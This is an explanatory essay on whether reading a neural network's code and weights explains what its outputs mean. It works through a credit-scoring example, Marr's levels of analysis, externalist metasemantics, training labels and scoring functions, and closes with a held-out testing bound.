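# Does reading a model's code and weights explain why its outputs carry information?

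## The question and the terms it needs

Banks, hospitals and web companies use computer programs whose outputs people treat as information about the world. Suppose a bank's program gives a loan applicant a credit score of 550, and the bank turns her down because it takes the score as a sign that she is a poor risk. What explains the link between that number and how likely she is to repay? We can look for an explanation inside the program, at its instructions and arithmetic, or outside it, at the records its makers built it from, how the bank uses it, and the borrowers themselves. Philosophers of language, philosophers of science and machine-learning researchers have all worked on parts of this question, mostly using different terms.

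In *Making AI Intelligible*, the philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine an applicant named Lucie who receives a score of 550 from a program named SmartCredit. Lucie asks what the 550 means, and the bank replies that it represents her creditworthiness. When she asks what *makes* it mean that, the bank shows her more and more of how the program works. Cappelen and Dever think this is mostly the wrong place to look for an answer.

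### Weights, activations and training

A program's code is the list of instructions a computer carries out. In an ordinary program, a person wrote the rule that turns inputs into outputs. In a neural network, the code fixes only the general form of the calculation (multiply the inputs by some numbers, add up the results, pass them on). An automatic procedure sets those numbers, which are called the *weights*.

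Suppose a toy scorer starts from 500, adds 5 points for every thousand dollars of yearly income, and subtracts 50 points for every missed payment. The 5 and the −50 are weights, and they are the same for every applicant. An applicant with an income of $30,000 and two missed payments gets 500 + 150 − 100 = 550. The 150 and the −100 are intermediate results, which depend on the applicant's income and missed payments. In a neural network, researchers call such numbers *activations*.

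SmartCredit is the same kind of thing, but much larger. It has ten layers of 128 "neurons", each a small calculation that takes in a list of numbers and passes new numbers to the next layer. That makes about 150,000 connections, each with its own weight.

In the story, the programmers set the network's 150,000 weights by *training* the network rather than typing them in. They have a database of millions of old cases, each with a person's records and the score a human credit assessor gave that person. The network produces a score for an old case, a formula measures how far that score is from the assessor's, and a procedure adjusts the weights slightly to shrink the gap. After a great many rounds, the network's scores come close to the assessors'. With a different database, the same starting network could have become a predictor of people's favourite films.

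A large enough network can memorise the old cases, so matching them proves little by itself. Developers therefore keep some cases out of training and check the finished network on those, in what is called a *held-out test*.

### Two senses of "carries information"

Smoke on a hillside carries information about fire because seeing it should raise your estimate of the chance that something there is burning. In this statistical sense, an output carries information about a fact if knowing the output changes the probability of that fact (P(fact | output) ≠ P(fact)). Suppose that 90 in 100 of a bank's applicants would repay, but only 60 in 100 of those who score 550. Then a score of 550 carries information about repayment, and information theory measures how much in bits. The score carries this information even if nobody intends it to or looks at it.

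The sentence "There is a fire on the hill" differs from smoke because it can be false. It has *content*, meaning that it represents the world as being a certain way, whether or not the world is that way. An onlooker who sees smoke from a fog machine and concludes that the hill is on fire has made a mistake, but the smoke is not a false statement.

The philosopher Fred Dretske built a theory on this contrast. *Dretske on Explaining Behavior* (Ludwig 1993) explains that, in this theory, a state *indicates* a fact only if, given certain fixed background conditions, the probability of the fact given the state is one. Indication in this strict sense cannot be mistaken, since the state occurs only where the fact does, whereas anything that represents can also misrepresent. Credit scores fail this standard, since some people with very low scores repay their loans. But the contrast doesn't depend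 on the strict standard. If Lucie scores 550 and later repays in full, her score was still statistical evidence of risk, and nothing in the statistics makes it *false*, since it can be false only if it has content.

Part of a rejection letter can have content without carrying statistical information, or carry statistical information without having content. Suppose a fault makes the program print 550 for every applicant. Lucie's letter still has the content that her creditworthiness is very poor, which may well be untrue. Yet the number carries no statistical information, because 90 in 100 of the people who receive it would repay, the same as in the whole pool. Now suppose the letter also lists each of the applicant's debts on a separate line. Thick letters go to people with many debts, so the probability of repayment differs with the thickness of the envelope. But the thickness has no content,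 so it can't be wrong about Lucie.

### Marr's cash register

We can also describe what a program is doing in more than one way. David Marr, a neuroscientist who moved to MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in the 1970s, argued in *Vision* (1982) that we have to describe an information-processing machine at three levels to understand it fully. He used a supermarket cash register as his example.

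The *computational* level covers what the machine computes and why. The register adds prices rather than multiplying them, and Marr explained this by the rules of shopping. Buying nothing costs nothing. The total doesn't depend on the order of the goods, or on whether the shopper splits them into two piles and pays for each separately. Returning an item for a refund cancels its price. Marr claimed that these conditions define addition, and that addition is therefore the right operation.

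(That last step is a little too quick. A register that cubed the prices, added the cubes and took the cube root would also satisfy all four conditions, and would charge about $4.50 for a $3 item and a $4 item together. One needs a further rule, such as that two of the same item cost twice as much as one, to exclude it. But the extra rule is also a fact about shopping, so Marr's general point stands.)

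The *algorithmic* level covers the choice of symbols for the numbers and the procedure that works on them. The register might use decimal digits and add from the right, carrying a one when a column exceeds nine, or it might use binary digits. The *implementation* level covers the physical system that executes the procedure. A child with a pencil may follow the same carrying procedure as the register's wires and transistors, and Marr mentions a machine built from Tinkertoys, a children's construction set, that uses the standard algorithm to play unbeatable tic-tac-toe.

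Marr thought that the levels were only loosely connected, with a wide choice at each, and that researchers most often neglected the computational level. He wrote that trying to understand perception by studying only neurons is like trying to understand flight by studying only feathers. The shape of a wing makes sense to someone who knows aerodynamics, which studying feathers alone does not teach.

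### Reading, tracing and reverse-engineering

*Implementation-level inspection* means examining a system's code, weights, circuits or step-by-step calculations, without looking at its surroundings or history. Different grades of inspection reveal quite different things.

The simplest approach is to read the code and the weights. Lucie's bank offers her a complete, fully labelled diagram of SmartCredit's connections, but she learns nothing from it. Her lack of training is only part of the problem. In *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019), which applies Marr's levels to a loan-risk program, Zednik points out that many machine-learning systems remain unpredictable even to someone who knows all their parameter values. Often, no one can tell in advance whether changing one weight will transform the system's behaviour or leave it looking the same.

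An inspector can also trace one calculation from start to finish. This is very informative in the toy scorer, where anyone can see that two missed payments took 100 points off the applicant's score. The bank also lets Lucie watch her own case. About 100,000 integers go in, one of which is her number of Twitter followers. Millions of operations follow, and 550 comes out. She points to a neuron in the middle whose first output is 13,483 and asks what that number means. The bank answers that it doesn't mean anything by itself.

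The most ambitious grade is reverse-engineering, in which researchers try to recover an algorithm that a person can understand from the model's weights and activations. This is the aim of *mechanistic interpretability*. According to *Mechanistic?* (2024), a history of the term, Chris Olah coined it, and it first appeared in public in a series of posts by OpenAI researchers between 2020 and 2021. The researchers compared their work to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) divides the work into two phases: finding the *circuit*, the smallest part of the network responsible for some behaviour, and then explaining the algorithm it carries out. One common tool is activation patching, in which researchers overwrite the activations at a chosen place in the network and see whether the output changes.

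*Solving the Black Box Problem* gives an imagined example of how explaining a credit model might succeed. Somewhere between input and output, the program combines many data points into a category that roughly matches "foolhardy". An applicant who once lost money in a Ponzi scheme falls into this category and gets a high risk value, although a bank employee would have noticed nothing odd about her. An engineer who finds the category learns something useful that she could not have learned from any list of weights.

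Researchers disagree about whether this is still a study of the *implementation*. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, put artificial neurons, circuits and activation patching on Marr's implementation level, alongside the study of brain cells, although they grant that neural networks blur the line between implementation and algorithm. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, put the discovery of circuits one level up, with representations and algorithms. They argue that someone who has only the raw network can describe its "algorithm" only trivially, as all the arithmetic from input to output. They add that any more illuminating description is an interpretation, and so no longer describes the bare implementation. Zednik reserves the implementation level for hardware, the chips on which a program runs, so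 weights aren't implementation as he uses the term.

Part of the trouble is that Marr's scheme has no obvious place for weights, which are more specific than an algorithm and less physical than a chip. An earlier version of the scheme, in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976), had four levels. One of them, between the algorithm and the hardware, was the level at which an algorithm is tied to particular mechanisms, and weights would fit well there.

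For the question about Lucie's score, where the evidence comes from matters more than which of Marr's levels the result belongs to. Someone who reads weights, traces a calculation or isolates a circuit is looking inside the system. Cases are harder when a researcher gives a component a name such as "foolhardy". To justify the name, she has to know what the inputs stand for and compare the component's activity with facts about actual applicants, so she also has to look outside the system. Marr similarly warned that inferring algorithms from recordings of brain cells calls for extreme caution, especially before one has a clear idea of what information the system needs to represent.

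### Three questions that begin with "why"

"Why 550?" is ambiguous. Lucie may want to know why *she* got 550 when her neighbour got 700, why the program turns records like hers into scores like that, or why such scores carry information about whether someone will repay a loan.

Dretske's distinction between triggering and structuring causes separates her own result from the program's general behaviour. Ludwig explains it with the thermostat in his house, which turns on the heater when the temperature drops below 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The drop in temperature is the *triggering cause* because it sets the process going. The *structuring cause* is the work of the person who wired the thermostat to the heater, which explains why the drop turns on the heater and not the washing machine. In *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, Dretske uses the example of a computer mouse. Moving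 the mouse triggers the movement of the cursor, while the hardware and the programming are structuring causes.

Lucie's records are the triggering cause of her score of 550. A full trace of her case shows, at least in principle, how they led to that score, though not in a form that would let her tell whether her income, her late payments or her taste in French film lowered it. The structuring cause is the training, which adjusted the weights towards their present values using millions of old cases. Someone who reads every weight knows how the program is set up to respond to records like Lucie's, much as someone who opens the thermostat can see which wire goes to the heater, but they would need the program's history to learn who or what set it up that way.

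Why the scores correlate with repayment is a question about how the program relates to the world, not about what caused its outputs. Zednik distinguishes two relations. The first, *f*, is the program's own mapping from input values to a risk value, say 0.794. The second, *f′*, is the regularity in the world that connects people's actual incomes, ages and addresses with their actual risk. An inspector can describe *f* by examining only the machine. To explain why *f* predicts risk well, she has to show that it corresponds to *f′*, and for that, in Zednik's phrase, she must start "looking out". He illustrates the danger with a well-known and probably apocryphal story about a network that learned to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones in photographs. It sorted the pictures correctly, but only because the friendly tanks had been photographed in sunshine and the enemy tanks under cloud. An inspector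 might find that the network responds to the sky, but she would have to look at the pictures to learn that the sky differed between friendly and enemy tanks.

Any link between SmartCredit's scores and repayment is even less direct, because its developers trained it to match human assessors, not to predict repayment. Testing it against more of the assessors' scores, held out from training, would show only that it matches assessors. If its scores do correlate with repayment, that is partly because the assessors were good at their jobs and today's borrowers resemble the earlier ones, and neither fact is recorded in the model's 150,000 weights.

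Whether a score means creditworthiness is a further question, as the jammed program that prints 550 for everyone shows. On Dretske's historical account of content, an internal state represents a fact if the system came to use that state to produce some output *because* the state indicated the fact. Ludwig objects that the content then comes too late to explain the output, since the state already produces the output by the time it acquires the content, and does so because of the earlier indication. He is criticising Dretske's explanation of human behaviour by beliefs, but the objection also applies to programs. Suppose some pattern of activations lowers Lucie's score because that pattern went along with low marks from the assessors during training. Someone could know this and still not know what makes 550 an assessment of Lucie's creditworthiness.

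## A prime-number program and a neural credit scorer

Lucie's question about what makes 550 an assessment of her creditworthiness belongs to *metasemantics*, the study of what makes a word, state or output mean what it does. The sound "cat" could have stood for dogs in English, so something must make it stand for cats. According to New Books Network's summary of *Foundations for Metasemantics* (2025), a book by Daniel Cohnitz and Jussi Haukioja, externalists think that facts about the world determine what a person's words mean, while internalists think that facts about the speaker do. Cappelen and Dever are externalists who extend the view to computer programs.

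The bank responded to Lucie by giving her the network diagram, the training history and the trace of her own case. From the diagram, even with all its weights, she could learn only which lists of numbers go with which scores, and the trace shows one such pairing in full detail.

The training history is a different sort of answer because it involves human assessors and the scores they gave, neither of which is part of the network. The bank offers this history as more detail about how the program works, but Cappelen and Dever later make it the core of their own answer.

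Lucie also has a practical reason to care. If her score of 550 means only that her records resemble those of people assessors marked down, she could accept it as accurate and still object to the bank using it to predict whether she will repay.

### The prime checker

For some programs, reading the instructions does seem to answer Lucie's kind of question. Cappelen and Dever give the example of a short program, in the programming language Python, that tests whether a number is prime (greater than 1, with no exact divisors except 1 and itself). When someone types in 5009, the program divides it by smaller numbers, starting from 2, and checks each remainder. The remainder is written "num % i" in Python, so 5009 % 2 is 1, 5009 % 3 is 2 and 5009 % 7 is 4. A remainder of 0 would show that the number isn't prime, as with 5007, which is 3 × 1,669. For 5009 no remainder is 0, so the program prints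 "5009 is a prime number".

Cappelen and Dever think that the program's steps explain why its output means that 5009 is prime. A reader who knows what a prime number is can follow the steps and see that they apply the definition. Nobody can do this with SmartCredit, whose millions of operations don't follow any definition of creditworthiness that a person could state.

Even the prime checker depends on interpretation, as they partly concede in a footnote, because someone has to read "num % i" as division. The computer's chips contain only voltages that switch between levels, and we call one pattern of switching a division because engineers designed the chip and the language to do arithmetic. The physical facts fit other descriptions too. Every real computer has limited memory, so one could describe it as computing a function that matches the remainder for every number that fits in memory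 and equals 5 for all larger numbers. Nothing the machine does would contradict this description. The American philosopher Saul Kripke made much the same point about adding machines in 1982.

A second problem is that the division steps don't give the printed sentence its meaning. A programmer typed the words "is a prime number" between quotation marks, and their meaning comes from English. If she mistakenly made the program start dividing at 3 instead of 2, it would print "4 is a prime number", since 3 doesn't divide 4 exactly. That output would be false, and it could be false only because it would still mean that 4 is prime. The division steps do explain why the program prints the sentence for 5009 and not for 5007, and why we can trust the output.

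A reader can still learn much more from the prime-number program's code than from SmartCredit's. Whether 5009 is prime depends only on mathematics, so a careful reader can prove from the code that the correct version never prints a falsehood, assuming the computer runs it properly. No proof about SmartCredit's code could show that its scores match how people repay their loans, because that also depends on what those people do.

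### Coins, names and water

In their fourth chapter, Cappelen and Dever conclude that what gives a program's output its content "isn't uniquely" computational. They compare meaning with the value of coins. A chemist can measure a coin's copper and nickel, but no chemical test will show that it is worth a pound. It has that value because a mint issued it under a particular law and shopkeepers accept it. A perfect forgery has the same composition but isn't worth a pound. Few people find this mysterious, and it may be no more mysterious that we can't see meaning in SmartCredit's weights.

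The analogy only shows that meaning *could* work like this. Cappelen and Dever take their arguments that it does from 1970s work on human language. One draws on Kripke's theory of names, in which parents name a baby, their friends learn the name from them, and other people learn it from the friends. Someone at the far end of this chain can use the name to talk about that person while knowing almost nothing about him. Kripke imagined a man who could say only that Richard Feynman was a physicist or something. That description fits thousands of people, yet when the man says "Feynman" he is talking about Feynman. A complete scan of his brain wouldn't show whom he means, because the rest of the chain lies outside his head.

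The other argument, which goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, uses believers with the same internal organization in different environments. One woman lives on Earth. Another lives on a planet where the rivers are filled with a different liquid that looks and tastes like water. Neither knows any chemistry, and everything in their minds to do with the liquid is organized the same way. When they say "water", the first woman is talking about water and the second about the other liquid. If that is right, what they mean depends on more than how their minds are organized.

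An internalist can reply that the two women share a meaning, roughly "the clear drinkable liquid around here", and that only the liquid it applies to differs. The dispute is old, and philosophers have recently begun surveying ordinary speakers about such cases.

The computer version of the argument is easier to set up, because a network works only on numbers. A film service might keep customer records with a column for late returns where the bank has late payments, and one for hours watched where the bank has income. By an enormous coincidence, the two databases might contain the same numbers in the same order, including the target scores. If both companies then trained the same starting network with the same procedure, they would end up with the same weights. An output of 550 would be a credit score at the bank, while at the film service it would estimate how much a customer will enjoy a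 certain film. An inspector who had only the weights could not tell which company they came from.

The internalist could respond that only the people who use a network, and not the network itself, mean anything by its outputs. But then the content still comes from outside the network. The example doesn't settle which outside facts matter, because the two companies differ both in how they trained their networks and in how they use them.

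### Anchoring by training

Cappelen and Dever choose training. They start from Kripke's theory, which can't apply to SmartCredit as it stands. In that theory, parents name a baby by looking at it and intending the name for it, but SmartCredit doesn't look at or intend anything. Philosophers included such details because they were thinking only about people. Cappelen and Dever propose to remove the human details and keep the underlying pattern, a step they call anthropocentric abstraction. In Kripke's theory, the pattern is that an early event ties a word to a thing, and later uses inherit the tie.

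For SmartCredit, the early event is training. The developers gave the network cases labeled "high risk" and adjusted its weights until its outputs matched the labels. The output matched to that label therefore means high risk. Cappelen and Dever call this *AI Anchoring*.

Anchoring is consistent with the bank's remark that 13,483, the number Lucie noticed in the middle of the network, doesn't mean anything by itself. The developers attached labels only to the final output, not to the intermediate numbers. But Zednik's engineer found a component that roughly matches "foolhardy", a label that no training case had. If the component means "foolhardy", something other than anchoring must have given it that meaning.

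Unlike a christening, real training data can also include wrong labels, a problem Cappelen and Dever discuss. Suppose that 3 in every 100 people labelled "high risk" were safe borrowers whose files a clerk had mixed up. The natural view is that those labels were mistakes and that SmartCredit's output means "high risk", not "high risk, or the victim of a filing error".

This is harder to maintain when the errors follow a pattern. Suppose clerks marked everyone from one district as high risk, although those people repaid as reliably as anyone else. The network would learn to give the whole district low scores. The cases labelled high risk are all either risky or from the district. If a low score means "risky or from the district", then no low score given to someone from the district is false. To call those scores false, we need a reason to treat the clerks' labels as errors, and the fact that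 the network was trained on them doesn't provide one.

Cappelen and Dever also consider the networks that developers sometimes train on records of invented people. No real borrower then stands at the start of the chain, where Kripke's theory has the baby. Yet if the invented borrowers were realistic, the network's output could surely mean the same as that of a network trained on real ones. An obvious repair is to run the chain through the people who made up the records, since they knew what "high risk" meant when they applied it to imaginary borrowers. This also helps with the clerks, who were using "high risk" in its ordinary sense when they misapplied it to the district.

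The problem with the repair is that training seems to be only one of several ways the network's output could get its meaning from English words. Printing "credit score" above the number might work just as well. Suppose a bank buys the film service's network, feeds it loan applications and prints "credit score" above each output. On the anchoring view, its 550s are about films. It would be more reasonable for Lucie to complain that the bank had sent her a worthless credit score. If she is right, use can override training, at least sometimes. This would still be a form of externalism, but a different one from Cappelen and Dever's.

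### Assessors or defaults

In the first chapter of Cappelen and Dever, the label on each old case is a score from a human assessor, while in the fifth it reflects whether the person *defaulted* (failed to repay). Training on these two databases could produce quite different networks.

Suppose the assessors distrusted freelancers, who repaid as often as people with salaries. A network trained on the assessors' scores will mark freelancers down, while one trained on defaults won't. If Lucie is a freelancer, her 550 from the first network may correctly predict what an assessor would have said but misstate how likely she is to repay. Whether the score is false depends on whether the labels tie it to what the assessors were trying to describe or to whatever caused them to write what they did. Kripke's theory favours the first option, since the assessors meant to describe creditworthiness, and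 people can refer to something even when they are badly wrong about it.

Training on actual defaults creates its own ambiguity. Someone with a 5 per cent chance of defaulting may still default, and her case then gets the same label as those of people who were always likely to. The labels record whether people defaulted, not how likely they were to do so. A developer who uses them therefore has to say whether an output of "high risk" means that a person will default or that she has a high probability of defaulting, which can be true even if she repays.

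The bank might also keep training the program after it starts using it. Costly defaults, which Cappelen and Dever discuss in their last chapter, could then complicate what a score means. Suppose the bank adjusts the weights for years according to how much money each default lost, and low scores gradually shift towards people with large loans. Does 550 still mean high risk, because that was the original label, or does it now mean that a default would be expensive? Place names have changed meaning in this way. "Madagascar" seems once to have named part of the African mainland, and it came to name the island through a misunderstanding. At some point the later uses outweighed the original one, though nobody could say exactly when. The final weights are only the net result of all the training, so we can't tell from them which rounds count towards the score's meaning.

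### Scoring functions

The formula that measures the gap between an output and its label, called a *scoring function*, adds another complication. Suppose the network gives each applicant a probability *p* of being high risk, and the truth *y* is 1 if she is and 0 if she isn't. The *Brier score* squares the gap:

Brier = (*y* − *p*)²

*Log loss* uses the probability that the network gave to the truth, which is *p* for a high-risk applicant and 1 − *p* for anyone else:

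Log loss = −log(probability given to the truth)

Lower is better for both. Cappelen and Dever compare two very bad outputs, 0.01 and 0.001, for an applicant who truly is high risk.

| Output | Brier, one class | Brier, both classes | Log loss (base 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.9801 | 1.9602 | 2 |
| 0.001 | 0.998001 | 1.996002 | 3 |

They give the Brier scores as 1.9602 and 1.996002. These figures sum the squared errors for "high risk" and "not high risk", which are always equal when there are only two classes. Their printed formula covers only one class, so it gives half these values. They also calculate log loss with base-10 logarithms. Natural logarithms, which are more usual in machine learning, would give 4.61 and 6.91. Whichever versions we use, lowering the probability given to the correct class from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the Brier score by less than 2 per cent and the log loss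 by half, so log loss penalises a confident mistake much more heavily.

To see how this might affect meaning, suppose an output means whichever property it tracks best, as measured by the scoring function. Here are four borrowers and the network's output for each.

| Borrower | Output | Did she default? | Would an assessor mark her high risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.001 | Yes | No |
| Bea | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
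| Cleo | 0.9 | Yes | No |
| Dina | 0.9 | Yes | No |

If we read the outputs as predictions of default, one is a terrible miss (Ana) and three are good hits. If we read them as predictions of the assessor's opinion, two are fairly bad misses (Cleo and Dina) and none is terrible. With the one-class formula, the Brier scores total 1.03 for default and 1.63 for the assessor's opinion, so default fits better. The log losses total 3.14 for default and 2.05 for the assessor's opinion, so the assessor's opinion fits better. The same outputs would therefore mean that someone will default if we use the Brier score, and that an assessor would disapprove of her if we use log loss.

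In training, however, the two formulas usually agree. Suppose 30 in 100 applicants with a certain record default, and the network gives all of them the same output *p*. Their average Brier score is 0.3(1 − *p*)² + 0.7*p*², which simplifies to *p*² − 0.6*p* + 0.3. This is lowest when *p* is 0.3, and so is the average log loss. With plenty of data and a flexible enough network, either formula should lead to much the same outputs. The formulas are more likely to disagree when the network is too simple to fit every group of applicants, or when somebody uses them to choose between two properties that the outputs might be about, as in the table.

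When that happens, something else has to determine which formula counts, and Cappelen and Dever appeal to knowledge. The philosopher Timothy Williamson had proposed that the right interpretation of a speaker is the one on which the speaker knows the most. Cappelen and Dever count the *interpreter's* knowledge instead, so they don't need to decide whether SmartCredit knows anything. On their view, the right theory of what fixes a program's content is the one that lets readers learn the most from the program's outputs.

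It isn't clear that this gives the answer they want. If the developers trained SmartCredit on assessors' scores, its outputs probably predict what an assessor would say better than they predict who will repay. Readers would then make fewer mistakes if they took a score of 550 to be about assessors. The bank would much rather know about repayment, but to use that as a reason, we would have to measure how useful knowledge is as well as how much of it there is, and usefulness depends on what each person wants to know. An auditor who suspects the assessors of prejudice against freelancers would find it more useful to know what the assessors would have said.

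A version of the problem also arises with the faulty program that prints 550 for everyone. If 550 meant only "this person has applied for a loan", every one of its outputs would be true. Cappelen and Dever can reply that their principle is for choosing a general theory, such as anchoring, not for assigning meanings to one program at a time. We would learn very little overall from a theory that gave every faulty program's outputs a trivial meaning. That reply seems right, but it doesn't help with the assessors, because there we were already comparing two general theories: that an output is about what the labellers were describing, and that it is about whatever their labels best predict.

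### What the inside can still contribute

Cappelen and Dever state their conclusion about looking inside a system more strongly as their book goes on. In the fourth chapter, they write that content "isn't uniquely" computational, so it may still be partly computational. They are also fairly cautious in the sixth chapter, where they write that people who look only at the program "cannot discover all the facts" about its content. By the last chapter, they write that content "cannot be found" inside the system at all.

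Their arguments support the first two claims much better than the third, which is the strongest. The coincidence between the bank and the film service shows that the weights alone don't settle what 550 means, but it doesn't show that they contribute nothing. The prime checker also counts against the third claim if its steps explain what its output means, as Cappelen and Dever say they do.

Lucie's case also depends on some internal facts. The 550 in her letter is about *her* because the calculation began from her records. If the program had confused two files and begun from her neighbour's, we might call the letter a false statement about Lucie or a misaddressed statement about the neighbour. In either case, we would discover the mix-up by tracing the calculation.

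The last chapter also moves between claiming that knowing how a program works is *unnecessary* for explaining what its output means and claiming that it is *irrelevant*. The second claim doesn't follow from the first. A doctor can explain a rash by saying that the patient touched poison ivy, without mentioning the immune system. But the immune system is relevant, because someone whose immune system didn't react to poison ivy wouldn't have got the rash.

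The weights may have a similar role in anchoring. Suppose two teams train copies of the same network on the same labelled cases, but one team makes each adjustment to the weights far too large, and its network ends up printing the same number for everyone. If only the working network's output means high risk, then the state of the weights is part of the explanation. A defender of anchoring could say that both outputs mean high risk and the second network is useless. But then a network can get its content from training that had no useful effect on it, and it becomes harder to see why training should matter more than the words the bank prints above the number.

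These arguments are all about content, and they don't transfer neatly to information in the statistical sense. Suppose a random-number generator happened to produce SmartCredit's exact 150,000 weights. A bank that installed the resulting program would get the same scores for the same applicants as SmartCredit's bank does. The scores would predict repayment equally well, so they would carry the same statistical information. But because no training produced the weights, the scores would have no anchor, and so no content on Cappelen and Dever's account, at least until people gave them some in another way.

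If anchoring is correct, the history of the labels is part of what it *is* for 550 to mean high risk. Training also explains how the bank got weights that work, but the statistical information the scores carry about repayment depends on the weights and the applicants, not on how the weights were produced. Examining the network therefore helps more in explaining why the scores are good evidence than in explaining what they mean, although explaining why they are good evidence also requires facts about the applicants.

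### Critics and later work

Reviewers have mostly placed the book within philosophy of language. Mścisławski, in *Is AI case that is explainable, intelligible or hopeless?*, describes it as a thorough analysis of many philosophical frameworks, from Kripke's work to a critical discussion of explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI systems' results understandable to people. Nikhil Mahant's review in *Philosophical Quarterly* says the whole project rests on the premise that outputs of neural networks seem to have the same contents as the corresponding human sentences. The book's task is then to explain how they have those contents, and Mahant describes its contribution as several high-level observations about how an account should proceed. A reader who rejects the premise may still find these observations interesting, but can't use them to decide whether 550 means anything.

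The premise has two parts, that the outputs have content and that this content is the same as ours. In a later handbook chapter, *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) consider the possibility that the second part is false. They ask how people could communicate with an AI system whose contents are alien to human speakers, and they expect that what fixes content in AI systems will also be somewhat alien. SmartCredit's 550, for example, might mean something close to "high risk" that no English phrase captures.

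This is in slight tension with their case against looking inside. They treat what fixes a system's content as contingent, so one kind of fact could fix it for people and another for programs. Externalism might still hold, because it could be a necessary truth that nothing has content without some relation to its surroundings, even if different relations matter for different systems. But if programs may get their content in ways that human speakers don't, then arguments about human names and human talk of water are weaker evidence about programs. Internal structure might matter more to the content of a neural network's outputs than to what a person means by "Feynman".

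In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), the same two philosophers go much further on the first part of the premise. They argue that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have beliefs, desires and intentions as well as meaningful outputs. They start from what the models observably do, such as answering questions and making suggestions, and reject arguments that start from the low-level details of the computation.

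*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* defends the opposite view on the grounds that an output has literal meaning only if certain kinds of intention lie behind it, and that language models can't plausibly have those kinds. An externalist might answer that *deference* can take the place of intentions. A man who knows almost nothing about Feynman can still talk about him by deferring to people who know more, and perhaps a language model's words get their meanings from its human sources in the same way. The paper rejects this reply, along with an internalist one on which meanings consist purely of relations among concepts. Deference might not be enough because the man already *intends* to use the name as other people use it.

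It is less certain that the argument would affect a credit score. Although SmartCredit has no intentions, the bank does, and it chose to present the number as a credit score, much as a thermometer's maker chooses to print a scale beside the tube. People can read a thermometer without attributing intentions to it. On that view, 550 would get its content from the bank's choices, whatever labels the developers used in training. The paper also allows that people can acquire true beliefs, and even knowledge, from meaningless outputs. So even if the number had no content, a bank could learn something about Lucie from it, provided the bank had good evidence that people with that number tend not to repay.

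## A stop-sign detector that is tested but not understood

An engineer might reply that nobody needs to know what gives 550 its content, because a bank only needs numbers that correlate with repayment. Alfred, an engineer who argues with a philosopher in Cappelen and Dever's second chapter, has roughly this attitude. One example in the chapter is SkinVision, a phone app that checks photographs of skin for signs of cancer. Alfred thinks that engineers don't need a theory of what such a program's outputs mean, and that philosophers should let them get on with their work.

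In their last chapter, Cappelen and Dever discuss a more developed version, the *No-Content-Just-Evidence* view. On this view, the outputs of AI systems have no content and are only evidence, as smoke is evidence of fire. Suppose a car has a dashboard lamp that blinks when a neural network detects a stop sign in the images from the car's camera. The driver needs the lamp to blink when there is a stop sign ahead and to stay dark nearly all the rest of the time, but she doesn't need the blinks to have content.

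The view removes several of the puzzles about Lucie's score. If 550 has no meaning, nobody has to decide whether the training labels or the words on the bank's letter give it one. But if the lamp blinks at a red balloon, we would like to say that it got something wrong, and on this view the blink was only misleading. Lucie couldn't call her score false either. She could still complain that the bank had treated weak evidence as strong, which may matter more to her.

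Saying that an output means whatever its designer intends is an easy way to give it content again, but it has a very odd result. Cappelen and Dever's second chapter has a perverse programmer who decides that a blinking light announces giraffes. If he had built the lamp in the car, his decision would change neither the weights nor when the lamp blinks. The lamp would still indicate stop signs as reliably as before and would carry no information about giraffes. Yet on this view, his private decision would have turned a day of useful warnings into a string of false reports about giraffes.

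Designers' public choices can still matter, since the example counts only against private intentions. If the programmer printed "GIRAFFE" under the lamp and sold the detector to safari parks, his customers could fairly complain of false reports, because they would be relying on a public label.

### The unknown property S

Cappelen and Dever's main objection to the evidence-only view concerns pictures from outside the training set. After training, the lamp blinks at the training pictures labelled "stop sign" and not at the others, so it responds to some property of images, S, that separates the two groups. S might be "contains a red octagon", "contains the letters STOP", or some relation among thousands of pixels that has no name in English. According to the objection, training gives us no reason to expect S to correlate with stop signs in new pictures. But a driver who treats a blink as evidence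 of a stop sign relies on that correlation.

If anchoring by training is correct, the output means "stop sign" whatever S turns out to be, so a blink at a balloon counts as a mistake. The evidence-only view can rely only on the correlation between S and stop signs, which is in doubt.

Cappelen and Dever also consider two networks trained on the same data. If their starting weights differ, the networks can end up responding to different properties, even if they agree on every training picture. One might blink at the red balloon while the other doesn't. On the evidence-only view they are two separate instruments, and the driver can't tell from their shared training which one to trust.

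The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed a general form of this problem. He defined "grue" to mean green before some time *t*, or blue after it. Every emerald examined before *t* is both green and grue, yet we expect later emeralds to be green. W. V. Quine's response, as Buckner (2020) explains in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, was that evolution shaped our sense of which things are alike, so we have some reason to trust it. A neural network doesn't share that evolutionary history, so if S is a property that no person would have thought of, Quine's response gives us no reason to expect S to keep occurring with stop signs.

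### Ten thousand fresh pictures

The objection seems right about training alone, but developers can also test the detector on held-out pictures from the roads where the car will drive, and count how often the lamp is wrong. They don't need to know what S is to do this. If those pictures often had S without a stop sign, or a stop sign without S, the developers would count many errors.

A theorem that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 tells us how far to trust the count. Let *e* be the lamp's true error rate over all the pictures it could meet on those roads, and let *ê* be its error rate on a random sample of *n* of them. For any margin ε:

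P(|*ê* − *e*| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2*n*ε²)

For 95 per cent confidence, we set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for ε, which gives ε = √(ln 40 / (2*n*)). With 10,000 pictures, this is √(3.689 / 20,000), or about 0.0136. So if the lamp is wrong on 1 per cent of the sample, we can be 95 per cent confident that its true error rate is below 2.4 per cent. With only 100 pictures, the margin would be 13.6 percentage points. The formula doesn't include the number of weights or anything else about the network's insides, so it also applies to a system that nobody understands.

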